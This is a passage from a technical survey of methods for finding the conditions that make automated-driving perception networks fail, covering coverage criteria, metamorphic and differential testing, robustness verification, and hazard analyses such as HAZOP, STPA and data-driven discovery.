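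Later criteria are stricter. *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) reviews about a dozen of them. K-multisection coverage, for example, divides each neuron's output range into k sections and counts how many the tests reach. Boundary coverage counts outputs outside the expected range, and surprise coverage measures how much a test's activations differ from those of the training data. Sign-sign coverage, described in *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020), adapts MC/DC by checking whether a change in one neuron's sign can by itself change the sign of a neuron in the next layer.

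### Does higher coverage expose more failures?

The most extensive test of this question is *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* by Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020). They took two standard attack algorithms, which change an image slightly to make a network give a wrong output, and added a term that raises coverage by rewarding evenly spread activations. By varying the settings, they generated 2,095 test sets, with more than 200,000 images in total, for eight networks, two of which steer cars. They then ran 64 experiments to check whether three desirable qualities increased with coverage.

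| Quality of the test set | Strong positive correlation with coverage | Negative correlation with coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks succeed in causing wrong outputs | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Images look natural | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Outputs are spread evenly over the classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

In most experiments, raising coverage did not help, and it often went with fewer failures and less natural images. The study counts successful attacks, so it doesn't directly show whether coverage helps find natural triggering conditions such as low sun. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making coverage the goal of test generation, though they do not call it useless. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result from *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*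 (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020), in which coverage-driven generation was less effective than ordinary gradient-based attacks at finding defects and making models more robust.

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offers an explanation for why the early studies seemed so promising. The criteria divide the space of possible activations very finely, and natural images are sparse in that space, while adversarial examples (images altered to fool the network) are everywhere. A method that searches for adversarial examples will therefore find many failures and also raise coverage, but it probably finds those failures because of the search rather than the coverage criteria.

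Pei and colleagues' figures fit this explanation. In three runs on handwritten digits, DeepXplore found 871, 789 and 734 failures without coverage as a goal, and 776, 680 and 658 when increasing coverage was also a goal. The altered images were more diverse with the coverage goal, as measured by the average difference in pixel values between each altered image and its original. But a network can still fail on two heavily altered images for the same reason.

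### The defence of newer criteria

Some researchers accept these criticisms of the early criteria but think better criteria can avoid them. A leading candidate is NLC, which Yuan and colleagues presented in 2023. It drops the threshold and measures how widely the outputs of each layer's neurons vary and how they vary together. NLC outperformed the older criteria in its developers' experiments.

Kim and colleagues examined NLC and found that it lacks basic properties of a coverage measure. Suppose two tests give a neuron the outputs +10 and −10. The variance is 100. Two more tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduce it to 62.5, so adding tests lowers the coverage. NLC's developers avoid this by ignoring any test that would lower the value, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. If the tests with +5 and −5 run first, all four count and the result is 62.5. In the other order, only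 the first two count and the result is 100. In experiments on real networks, the order changed the result by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a team cannot use it to decide when to stop testing.

Kim and colleagues also question the evidence for NLC. The experiments rated criteria by whether they gave more diverse test sets higher scores, on the assumption that they should. This doesn't show that test sets with higher scores find more failures.

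Other refinements have reportedly done better. In *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020) consider only the neurons that matter most for the output and report that this works on several datasets, though they too used adversarial images. Input domain coverage measures the variety of the test images instead of neuron activity. A second network describes each image by a few learned features, and the method counts which combinations of features the tests include. Kim and colleagues note that this measure correlates strongly with the number of faults found. But the second network also learns its features from data, and if those data include no wheelchairs, it may have no feature for them.

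Burton requires a clear correlation between the measures used in a safety argument and the failures that remain in the system. Neuron coverage does not yet meet this requirement. Developers can take low coverage as a sign that their test set is too narrow, but high coverage is not evidence that the detector lacks any particular insufficiency.

### Metamorphic testing

A coverage figure doesn't show whether an output is right. For that, a tester normally needs labels, which people have to draw by hand. Metamorphic testing avoids labels by comparing two outputs of the same model. The tester alters an image in a way that should have a known effect on the output. Adding rain to a street scene, for example, should not make a pedestrian disappear. For a network f that outputs a steering angle, the corresponding requirement is

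|f(rain(x)) − f(x)| ≤ δ

where δ is a tolerance, perhaps a few degrees. Nobody has to know the correct angle for x.

Harel-Canada and colleagues describe two such methods for steering networks. DeepTest shifts, rotates and otherwise distorts road images, and uses neuron coverage to guide the choice of changes. DeepRoad trains a generative network to redraw a clear scene in rain or snow. It exposed new faulty behaviour without using any coverage metric, which is another sign that the altered images, rather than the metric, expose the faults. Even a simple change can cause an error. In an example from Pei and colleagues, a steering network correctly turned left on one image but turned right, into the guard rail, on a slightly darker copy.

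The method gives false alarms when the altered image is unrealistic or when the correct output has changed. If the simulated rain hides the pedestrian completely, the detector is right to report nobody. A generative network may also remove a distant pedestrian when it redraws the road. Somebody then has to check the images, which brings back part of the manual work. Choosing changes that raise neuron coverage probably leads to more false alarms, since higher coverage was associated with less natural images in 44 of 64 experiments. The test also counts harmless differences as failures if the tolerance δ is very small, and misses real failures if δ is large.

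A more serious limit for safety is that metamorphic testing does not catch errors the model makes consistently. If the detector misses the man in the reclining wheelchair in both dry weather and rain, its two outputs agree and the test passes. Metamorphic testing can therefore reveal people whom a detector loses because of rain, darkness or a tilted camera, but not people it never finds.

A different relation could reveal that the detector misses wheelchair users. Pasting a picture of the man in the wheelchair into an empty street should add one pedestrian to the detector's list. This test needs no labelled street scenes, but the tester has to think of wheelchair users and have a picture of one.

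### Differential testing

Differential testing gives the same image to several models built for the same task. If one steers left and the others steer right, at least one of them is wrong. The method needs no labels to find the disagreement, but someone still has to decide which model made the mistake.

DeepXplore searches for such disagreements. It starts with an image x for which all the models give the same class c and chooses one model, j, to push away from the others. It then changes the image step by step to increase

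Σ Fᵢ(x)[c] − λ₁ · Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ · fₙ(x)

Here Fᵢ(x)[c] is the probability that model i assigns to class c, and the sum runs over all models except j. The first two terms keep the other models predicting class c while model j moves away from it. The last term raises the output of a neuron n that no test has yet activated. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance these aims.

Pei and colleagues applied the method to the three steering networks, allowing it only to make whole images lighter or darker. From 2,000 starting images, it found between 1,720 and 1,930 disagreements per network. The networks were clearly sensitive to lighting, but the counts are a poor measure of how many separate insufficiencies they had because, as Pei and colleagues point out, tiny variations on one image can produce many failures with the same cause.

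Differential testing can also uncover faults in training data. Pei and colleagues relabelled 30% of the nines in a handwritten-digit dataset as ones, trained a network on it, and compared that network with one trained on the correct labels. They identified 95.6% of the wrong labels by looking for the training images most similar to those on which the two networks disagreed. However, developers seldom have a second network that they know was trained on correct labels.

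The method cannot find an error that all the models share. Suppose three detectors each miss 5% of pedestrians. If their misses are independent, the chance that the other two also miss a pedestrian that one detector missed is 0.05², or 0.25%, so comparing the three exposes 99.75% of any one detector's misses. But suppose 2% of pedestrians belong to groups absent from everyone's training data, and all three detectors miss them. Each detector's other misses then amount to 3% of pedestrians, so the comparison exposes only about 60% of its misses. Almost all of the other 40% are pedestrians from the absent groups.

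Shared errors are likely in practice. The three steering networks differed somewhat in architecture, but Pei and colleagues trained them all on the same dataset, so any road condition missing from it was missing for all three. Models trained by different companies on different recordings would be a better comparison, but they could still share gaps. Children, for instance, are scarce in many public datasets.

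A majority vote can even spread an error. Pei and colleagues used votes to label new training images automatically, which improved accuracy on handwritten digits by up to 3%. But if two detectors miss the man in the wheelchair and the third finds him, the vote marks the third as wrong, and retraining would train it to miss him too. Differential testing is therefore best at finding errors peculiar to one model, such as those caused by its architecture or by faults in its labels.

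### What a robustness proof guarantees

Tests can only try individual images. Formal verification can cover a whole set of images at once, and the property that researchers most often try to prove is local robustness. For an image x and a small number ε, it requires that

for every x′ with |x′ₖ − xₖ| ≤ ε for all pixel values k, f(x′) has the same class as f(x)

In other words, no combination of small pixel changes may alter the result. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, and a typical ε is between one and eight steps on that scale. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each can go down by one step, stay the same or go up by one, there are 3³⁰⁷² possible images, a number with more than 1,400 digits. A proof covers all of these images, which are far too many to test individually.

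Verification tools do this by calculating bounds. Suppose a pixel value p can lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Two neurons each output p, and the pedestrian score is the first neuron's output minus the second's, plus 0.65. The score is always 0.65, which is above a threshold of 0.5. But a simple tool that treats the neurons as independent allows for 0.4 from one and 0.6 from the other, so it can only bound the score between 0.45 and 0.85. Because that range extends below 0.5, the tool splits the range of p at 0.5 and calculates again. In each half the score lies between 0.55 and 0.75, which proves that it stays above the threshold.

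Tools for real networks use tighter bounds, but the best ones still combine bounding with splitting. If the property is false, they may find a counterexample, which is an image that changes the result. They often run out of time first, because a large network may need an enormous number of splits.

### How large a network the tools can handle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 13 tools in an annual competition. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The table gives its results on five sets of problems involving images.

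| Network | Permitted change | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters | To between one pixel and all of them | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| A reduced version of the object detector YOLO | Small changes to the pixels | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | Each pixel value by up to 1 to 15 steps | 0 | 36 | 9 |
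| Vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters | Each pixel value by up to one step | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Classifiers of indoor objects with 0.5 to 7.4 million parameters | Tiny camera movements | 93 | 6 | 1 |

Size alone does not determine the difficulty. The tool handled all 18 problems for VGG-16, some of which allow only a single pixel to change, but failed on more than a third of the problems for transformers roughly 2,000 times smaller. Transformers, a newer type of network, use more complicated operations that are harder to bound. (The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the transformer problems, had removed the easiest ones in advance.)

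The YOLO problems are the closest to pedestrian detection. The tool had to prove that the detector would still report the object in at least one box, which rules out a missed detection under the permitted changes. But the researchers who set the problems replaced the main part of the detector with a much smaller network, and the images measure only 52 by 52 pixels. A 1,920 by 1,080 camera image has more than 700 times as many pixels.

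The traffic-sign results show that verification tools can also find weaknesses. Two of the three classifiers recognise more than 95% of German signs, and the third recognises 82%. Even so, α,β-CROWN found a damaging change for 36 of the 45 problems and proved none of the 45 safe.

Training a network to be easier to verify makes it less accurate. One such network in the competition classifies 83.5% of a standard set of small photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness to changes of two steps for 66.0%. A network trained for changes of eight steps classifies only 57.2% correctly, with proofs for 35.5%. No manufacturer would give up that much accuracy in a pedestrian detector for such a guarantee.

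A proof is also only as reliable as the tool that produces it, and verification tools have coding faults like other software. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one result that the organisers counted as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but that set contains hardly any false properties, so a tool that always answered "proved" would have scored just as well. The competition includes problems with known answers to catch incorrect results. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, had no incorrect results and came second overall.

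### Why a proof about one image doesn't reach the wheelchair

Suppose engineers prove that a detector finds a standing adult in one image, even if every pixel value changes by up to eight steps. A picture of the man in the reclining wheelchair in the same place would differ from that image in hundreds of pixels, many by 50 steps or more, so the proof would not cover it. Proofs for a million other images of standing adults would not cover it either, because each applies only to small changes to its own image.

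The engineers could use an image of the man himself as the starting point. If the detector misses him and the property requires only that the result stay the same, a proof shows that the detector also misses him in every slightly altered copy. If the property requires the detector to find him, the detector already fails on the original image, and running it once would show this without a proof.

Local robustness therefore concerns one insufficiency, the oversensitivity to tiny changes for which Burton recommends adversarial training. Verification can find this oversensitivity around a given image or rule it out, but it cannot detect missing groups, new kinds of object or wrong labels.

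### Proofs about camera movement, shear and fog

Ordinary changes in a scene can be small to a person but large in pixel values. If the camera turns so that the image shifts by one pixel, a dark pixel at the edge of a white road marking may become white, a change of up to 255 steps. Fog has a similar effect. In a common model, a pixel showing something at distance d changes from brightness I to

I · e^(−βd) + A · (1 − e^(−βd))

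where A is the brightness of the fog and β its density. In white fog with a visibility of about 150 metres (β = 0.02 per metre), a black coat at 50 metres brightens by about 161 steps. No proof for changes of eight steps covers that.

Researchers have tried to verify such changes directly for the indoor classifiers in the competition. They calculated the lowest and highest value each pixel takes while the camera moves, and used these as the permitted range. The proofs are sound, but the range grows quickly, so the movements have to be tiny, such as 0.00025 degrees or 0.01 millimetres, which a car at 50 km/h covers in less than a millionth of a second.

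Another approach puts a generative network in front of the network under test. A few numbers control the image it generates, and a verification tool tries to prove a property for every value in a range of those numbers. In one set of problems, the generator shears handwritten digits. The tool α,β-CROWN solved all 72, proving the property in 64 and finding counterexamples in 8. In another set, closer to driving, the generator produces an image of a vehicle ahead at a chosen distance, and the network under test estimates that distance from the image. Four more numbers control the surroundings. The tool proved that the estimate stays close to the chosen distance in 8 of 21 problems and found counterexamples in 12.

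None of the problems Ladner and colleagues describe involves fog. In principle, developers could add the fog formula as an extra layer and let the tool vary β. The proof would then cover every density in the chosen range, but only for fog that follows the formula and only for the scene in the original image. Proofs that use generative networks also cover only the images the generator can produce. If its training data contained no wheelchairs, it will probably never produce an image of one.

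Some proofs cover much larger parts of an operating domain, but they are for networks with very few inputs. ACAS Xu, a family of small networks that advise pilots how to turn to avoid a collision, takes five numbers that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft. Some proofs for it originally took days or never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems, taking less than two minutes per problem. Engineers can state what the advice should be for a whole region of those five numbers. For a camera, nobody can specify the region of pixel values that contains all pedestrians, so a robustness proof has to start from an image that somebody has already collected.

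## How can engineers predict triggering conditions by analysis?

Engineers analyze a description of the system and its surroundings to predict which conditions might make the detector fail, before anyone has recorded those conditions. A robustness proof, by contrast, needs an image to start from. The example in this section is Hawkins's camera for detecting stop signs.

### The task in Clause 7 of ISO 21448

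Engineers first use a hazard analysis (Clause 6) to identify what the vehicle could do wrong, such as driving past a stop sign or offering hands-off driving on the wrong road, and then look for the causes in Clause 7. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) describes two objectives for Clause 7. Engineers identify potential functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions, and then estimate how likely the resulting hazards are, to judge whether the system's response is acceptable. If the risk is too high, they modify the system.

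The clause in the ISO standard has separate headings for planning algorithms, for sensors and actuators, and for misuse, but none for perception algorithms. Czarnecki and Kuwajima also point out that the standard suggests analysing the system's architecture but gives no concrete method.

Hawkins lists six features that the stop-sign camera's detector must handle. Rain and fog each have four levels, glare has four settings, and ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign have three each. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. With 43 classes of sign, there are 74,304 combinations of sign and conditions, more than the roughly 52,000 images in the dataset. Hawkins requires samples only for viable combinations, and the developers merged some rare classes, but many combinations would still have few images or none. The list is also deliberately simplified, with no entry for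 snow or for a lorry carrying stop signs to roadworks. The methods below can produce a fuller list.

### Guide words

Hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP) comes from the chemical industry. Engineers divide a plant into parts, list the parameters of each part, and combine every parameter with guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse". "No" and "flow", for example, might suggest a blocked pipe. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) notes that the method assumes problems arise only from deviations from the intended design. This assumption does not hold for a neural network, which can miss a sign while working as designed.

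In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues (2015) largely avoided this difficulty by applying the guide words to the whole path from the scene to the result. They divided this path into seven parts: light sources, the medium the light passes through, single objects, groups of objects, the camera's optics, its electronics and the algorithm. The parts have 52 parameters in total, and pairing each parameter with 17 guide words gave 884 combinations. At least three people worked through each part separately before the team compared and merged their findings. The result was 947 entries, since one combination can suggest several problems. According to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger, the work took nine experts a year.

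The first three columns below paraphrase entries from the list, and the last applies them to the stop-sign camera.

| Part and parameter | Guide word | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light source: intensity | More | The light is stronger than expected | Headlights turn a reflective sign into a white patch |
| Object: reflectance | As well as | The surface is both shiny and dull | A peeling sign reflects light in patches |
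| Objects: reflectance | Close | A reflecting object is nearer than expected | A shop window mirrors a stop sign in a side street |
| Electronics: exposure | Less | The exposure is shorter than expected | A sign under trees comes out almost black |

To test the list, Zendel and colleagues applied it to stereo vision, which calculates distances by matching points between images from two cameras. Six experts judged 289 of the 947 entries relevant and looked for them in three public datasets. They found 76 in KITTI, the German driving dataset, and 34 and 57 in two indoor datasets. At least 122 of the 289 appeared in none of the three, and more if any entry appeared in more than one dataset.

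The experts then outlined the affected areas in the images, and the team ran six stereo algorithms on the images. For every algorithm on every dataset, the error rate was higher in the outlined areas than in the whole images, by a factor of 1.05 to 2.23. Boxes of the same size in random places gave about the same error rates as whole images, so the size of the areas does not explain the difference. Zendel et al. (2017), in *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, repeated the exercise with nine algorithms and again found that images with listed hazards tended to be the difficult ones.

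This is good evidence that the experts can recognise difficult conditions for stereo matching. It is weaker evidence that they can do so for trained detectors, because people designed the matching rules of the six original algorithms and could reason about where those rules would fail. The training data are also not one of the seven parts, so the procedure does not directly prompt analysts to ask which kinds of sign or pedestrian the data lack.

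### Control actions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, starts from the vehicle's actions instead of the scene. It suits hazards that arise between components which all work as designed. The analysts

1. name the losses to prevent, such as a collision at a junction, and the hazards that could lead to them,
2. draw the system as a set of controllers, the commands they give and the feedback they receive,
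3. ask when each command would be unsafe, and
4. look for causes of each unsafe command.

In its third step, STPA distinguishes four ways a command can be unsafe. The table applies them to braking for a stop sign in Hawkins's architecture, where a database tracks detected objects and passes them to a decision component. The causes in the table are partly invented.

| Type | Unsafe command | Possible cause |
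|---|---|---|
| Missing | The car does not brake at the sign | The database is full and discards the sign |
| Given when unsafe | The car brakes on an open road | The detector takes an advertising board for a stop sign |
| Wrong timing | The car brakes too late | A hedge hides the sign until the last moment |
| Wrong duration | The car releases the brakes before the line | The sign leaves the camera's view and the database drops it |

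Hawkins mentions that the database has a finite capacity, so it has to merge or discard objects. A busy junction could therefore be a triggering condition even if the detector finds every sign. An analysis of the camera alone would miss this, just as it would have missed that the tracking software in Tempe discarded the woman's earlier positions.

STPA is less helpful for analyzing the detector itself. It prompts analysts to ask why the detector might miss a sign, but they have to supply the visual reasons themselves, perhaps from a guide-word list. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024), a German paper that uses STPA to find triggering conditions, mentions a lack of practical guidance among the main criticisms of the method. SAE J3187, a recommended practice for vehicle engineers, does provide some guidance on using STPA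 for SOTIF, including a case study of a slow automated vehicle.

### Failure-mode tables and cause trees

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers start from the components and list in a table how each one can fail, with the effects, causes and countermeasures. One line for the stop-sign camera might read: "Classifier; labels a stop sign as a speed limit; car does not stop; snow covers the lettering; compare with the map." The table is easy to fill in and check, but each line usually covers only one failure.

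Fault tree analysis works downwards from an unwanted event and can show how causes combine. Suppose the car uses a map of known stop signs as a backup for the camera. It then passes a sign without stopping if the detector misses the sign AND the map lacks it, OR if the database discards it. If the detector misses 1 sign in 1,000 and the map lacks 1 in 100, independence would give a probability of

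1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 100,000

for the first branch. But suppose half of the missed signs are temporary ones at roadworks, which look unusual and are never on the map. The probability is then at least 1/1,000 × 1/2, or 1 in 2,000, which is 50 times higher. The tree shows where the engineers assumed independence, but they still have to think of the roadworks. (A Bayesian network, which Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer (2023) use in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, can represent such dependencies directly.)

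### Combining scene elements with sensor principles

*An Ontology-based Method to Identify Triggering Conditions for Perception Insufficiency* (Xing, Jia and colleagues, 2022) generates triggering conditions from two ontologies, which are structured lists of concepts, their properties and their relationships. One ontology covers the scene, with objects the car must respond to (such as pedestrians), things it should ignore (such as leaves) and changes in the environment (such as rain). The other covers the stages of perception, from receiving the light or laser signal to classifying and tracking an object.

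The analysts choose a scene element and a perception stage, then consider how each property of the element could, at its worst, affect that stage. For example, a very dark surface greatly weakens a reflected laser signal. They also consider relationships between elements, such as one hiding, covering, carrying or resembling another. For the stop-sign camera, they might think of a branch hiding the letters or the lorry carrying a sign to roadworks. They then rate each condition from 1 to 4 for probability and for criticality to help decide what to test first.

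Xing and colleagues applied the method to their automated road sweeper, which has a camera to recognise pedestrians and cyclists and two lidars to detect kerbs and other obstacles. They derived 87 conditions from seven scene elements and staged 20 of these conditions on a campus road, with the following results.

| Result | Conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Near-collision, safety driver intervened | 2 | Water droplets on the lidar |
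| Wrong classification and risky behaviour | 6 | A squatting pedestrian |
| Hesitant braking | 5 | A pedestrian whose umbrella hides the head |
| Unintended but harmless behaviour | 2 | A billboard with a picture of a person |
| No confirmed effect | 5 | A streetlamp behind a pedestrian at night |

The tests also exposed a weakness in the vehicle's response. When the camera failed to recognise a pedestrian, the lidar still detected an obstacle, but the sweeper treated it as static and tried to drive around it instead of waiting. The same happened when leaves covered part of the camera, because the sweeper had no effective way to check whether its sensors were working. Engineers could correct both problems without retraining the network, so the second task in Clause 7 is worth carrying out as well as the first.

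A success rate of 15 out of 20 is impressive, but we can't assume it holds for the other 67 conditions, because the team chose the 20 as typical examples and not at random. The tests had no comparison group, so we don't know how many of the 15 a few engineers would have quickly thought of without the method. We also don't know how many effective conditions the method missed.

### Sequences of errors

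The methods so far mostly produce statements such as "glare causes a missed sign", which do not specify how many misses are dangerous. Czarnecki and Kuwajima's SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model (STEAM) adds error sequences to the cause-and-effect model in ISO 21448. A hazardous error pattern describes a class of sequences, such as "at least 19 misses in 150 frames".

STEAM also separates conditions that affect the sensor data from conditions that determine whether a mistake causes harm. An obstacle in the lane does both, while its colour can affect only the data and the road's grip affects only the outcome. Only conditions that affect the sensor data can be triggering conditions, so engineers have fewer candidates to consider.

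The companion method, Model-based SOTIF Analysis of Failures and Errors (MoSAFE), derives the dangerous patterns by working backwards. Engineers first calculate which interruptions of braking lead to a crash. They then determine which tracker outputs would cause those interruptions, and which detector outputs would cause those tracker outputs. They stop at the neural network because nobody can work out which images produce a given series of misses. Instead, they estimate the probability of the pattern by testing.

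In Czarnecki and Kuwajima's example, a car travelling at 54 km/h approaches a stopped vehicle 117.5 metres ahead. Braking gently, it would take 15 seconds to stop, or 150 frames at ten frames a second. The worst case is a single interruption in braking at the worst moment, during which the car speeds up. The car would have to go at least 1.97 seconds without braking to hit the vehicle, so fewer than 19 missed frames cannot cause a crash, however they are distributed. Fewer than 35 cannot cause a crash of the highest severity class. These limits ignore reaction delays and errors in the measured distance.

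The researchers then adjusted the model to a real driving system and checked it in a detailed simulator. The model predicted that up to 16 consecutive misses would be safe. In 100 simulated runs for each number of misses, 23 consecutive misses caused no collisions, 24 caused collisions in 17% of runs, and 27 caused collisions in every run. The prediction was conservative, mainly because the real system accelerated less during the misses than it did in the model.

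The same reasoning applies to Hawkins's requirement that the detector find the sign in 95% of frames. At 50 km/h, the car needs 48 metres to stop with gentle braking at 2 m/s² and 14 metres with hard braking at 7 m/s². Ignoring delays, the detector can miss the sign in about the first 70 of roughly 170 frames and the car can still stop gently. It can miss about the first 140 and the car can still stop at the line. If the 95% applied to each sign, it would allow only about nine misses. If it were an average over many signs, the detector could meet it even while missing one sign in every frame. A requirement based on sequences of misses would rule out the dangerous sequences and still allow the harmless ones.

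### Do different analysts find the same conditions?

If two teams independently list the triggering conditions for the same camera, the overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of how many conditions both have missed. Suppose one team lists 60 conditions, the other lists 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's conditions, so it has probably found about half of all conditions, which suggests a total of 100. Together the teams have found 80, so about 20 remain. If the teams tend to miss the same conditions, the overlap is larger than it would be by chance and the estimate is too low.

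The studies above do not provide such figures. Zendel and colleagues had several experts cover each part, but the total of 947 comes from the merged list, so it does not measure how much the experts agreed. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) cautions that a HAZOP's success depends greatly on the analysts' ability and teamwork. Experts can also disagree about what counts as a triggering condition. Conrad and Schildbach reviewed an STPA of a lane-keeping system and concluded that some of its triggering conditions did not seem to meet the definition in ISO 21448.

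In a related task, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, had two safety engineers independently review each case in a collection of industrial hazard analyses. The engineers agreed on about 90% of the entries, but they were checking analyses that others had already written, which is much easier than producing the same list from scratch.

### Drafts by language models

Wu and colleagues used the collection to test nine language models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The 3,000 cases all concern one malfunction, unintended drive force, in different traffic situations. The models had to describe the hazard and then rate it under ISO 26262.

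They identified the people at risk almost perfectly in most settings, but did much worse at explaining how the malfunction leads to the hazardous event in the given situation. The best average score for agreement with the experts' explanation was 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. They were also poor at assigning the final safety level, with a best macro-F1 of 0.261. Macro-F1 gives rare and common levels equal weight, and a perfect score is 1.

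The most dangerous mistake is to rate a hazard as QM (no special safety measures) when the experts assigned a level from A to C. The models did this in 14.9% of such cases, and in 41.0% when asked to write out their reasoning first. Newer models may do better, and these rates apply to malfunctions, not triggering conditions. Still, they are a strong argument against using a model to decide which hazards engineers can ignore.

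Results for STPA sound more encouraging. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports high accuracy when language models complete parts of real analyses. But people had set up those analyses, so the result does not show that a model would find conditions they had overlooked.

Using a language model also creates new hazards in the analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI-assisted safety tool and finds, for example, that someone could steer the analysis by tampering with the system description, or that the tool could send out a report with unresolved errors. For now, a sensible use is to have a model propose conditions and engineers decide which to discard, because a good suggestion may reveal a gap and an irrelevant one takes only a few minutes to reject.

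### Do people and networks find the same things difficult?

The main objection to all these methods is that analysts list what people find hard to see, while networks can fail for other reasons. Xing and colleagues concede that analysing the recognition algorithm theoretically is impractical, and instead assume that it fails when features such as colour, texture and shape are missing or distorted. Hawkins's team added test images with combinations of conditions, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. They chose combinations that are hard for human drivers or had troubled earlier automated systems, though only the latter criterion draws on how machines fail.

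The road sweeper tests weakly support the objection. The sweeper misclassified a pedestrian whose legs were hidden behind traffic barrels and behaved riskily. When the pedestrian also wore clothes similar in colour to the barrels, which most people would consider harder, the sweeper only hesitated. That could be chance, but Khoshkdahan and colleagues' much larger study found that detectors did worse on pedestrians with straight arms, a condition hardly any analyst would have listed.

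Czarnecki and Kuwajima argue that identifying triggering conditions may be neither feasible nor necessary. A detector may miss an object because of its background, or because of noise or a general appearance that nobody can describe. Proving the cause would require a second image that differs only in that respect, which may be impossible to obtain. They instead propose dividing the operating conditions into groups, measuring how often hazardous error patterns occur in each, and weighting the results by how often each group occurs on the road. Engineers can then use lists of known triggering conditions to choose the groups and the test data, and the lists need not be complete.

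In Hawkins's fog test, the team expected fog to be particularly difficult for the camera, so it added increasingly dense artificial haze to the images. The chosen model met the required mean average precision of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. The analysis only had to identify fog as a condition to test, because the test itself measured how much the detector could tolerate.

This reply works well for conditions that are common but hard to name. If red shopfronts often confuse the detector, the misses will raise the measured error rate even if nobody works out the cause. The reply works less well for rare conditions, because the test data may not contain them. It could take hundreds of thousands of frames to capture one image of a man in a reclining wheelchair by chance, but an analyst listing the ways a pedestrian's shape can vary might think of him in a minute. Neither approach is likely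 to find a condition that is both rare and hard for people to imagine.

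## How are triggering conditions found in recorded data and simulation?

Engineers can start from a detector's mistakes instead of imagining triggering conditions in advance. They run the detector on recorded or simulated scenes and look for what the failures have in common. They can then add what they find to the lists that experts drew up. Adee (2023) notes in a thesis on such methods, *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*, that engineers generally treat a safety model as a one-time product, although the surroundings of an automated car keep changing.

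### Scenes that the known conditions do not explain

Adee and colleagues developed a method to find conditions missing from the experts' list. They tried it on a neural network that detects vehicles in lidar data, using recordings mostly from European motorways. Two experts first drew a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each effect has a table of probabilities. In their diagram, the detector may miss a vehicle because something hides part of it, because the edge of the field of view cuts it off, or because of reflections, which depend on the road surface and the light.

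A program then fills in the tables by counting cases in 80% of the data. In an invented example, that 80% contains 10,000 vehicles. The detector misses 140 of the 7,000 fully visible ones (2%) and 1,200 of the 3,000 largely hidden ones (40%).

The other 20% of the data is the test set. Each vehicle in it gets a p-value, the share of the 10,000 vehicles whose outcome was at least as improbable. Missing a fully visible vehicle is the rarest outcome, so its p-value is at most 1.4%. This is below the 5% limit, so the vehicle counts as one unusual case. A hidden vehicle that was missed ties with 1,200 others, which gives it a range of p-values from 1.4% to 13.4%. About 30% of that range is below the limit, so it counts as 0.3 of a case.

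The program flags a scene if its unusual cases add up to more than 5% of its vehicles. For a scene with ten vehicles, the limit is 0.5. One missed visible vehicle exceeds this limit because the known conditions do not explain the miss. They do explain a missed hidden vehicle, so one such miss is not enough to flag the scene.

On average, the method flagged 3.68% of the test scenes, few enough for people to inspect. The experts examined 62 scenes with unexplained missed detections. They suggested a new condition in 33 and attributed the other 29 to chance. They most often suggested traffic density and vehicle dimensions, in 20 scenes each. In five scenes they noticed cars loaded on a trailer, and in eight they found wrong labels, which are data faults, not triggering conditions.

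In the last step, the experts add a suggested condition to the diagram, relearn the tables and count the flagged scenes again. If the condition explains some of the failures, fewer scenes should be flagged.

| Change to the diagram | Change in flagged scenes | Experts' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density affects missed detections | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density affects how much of a vehicle is hidden | −49.5% | Accepted |
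| Traffic density affects reflections | +7.8% | Rejected |
| Motorway or town affects missed detections | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
| Parked, stopped or moving affects missed detections | +29.0% | Rejected |
| Cut-off vehicles no longer affect missed detections | +0.5% | Inconclusive |

The comparison of motorways and towns was inconclusive because only 863 of about 200,000 data points came from towns. The result for traffic density is plausible, since vehicles in dense traffic hide one another. But Adee and colleagues concede that the actual cause might be an unidentified third condition that occurs alongside dense traffic.

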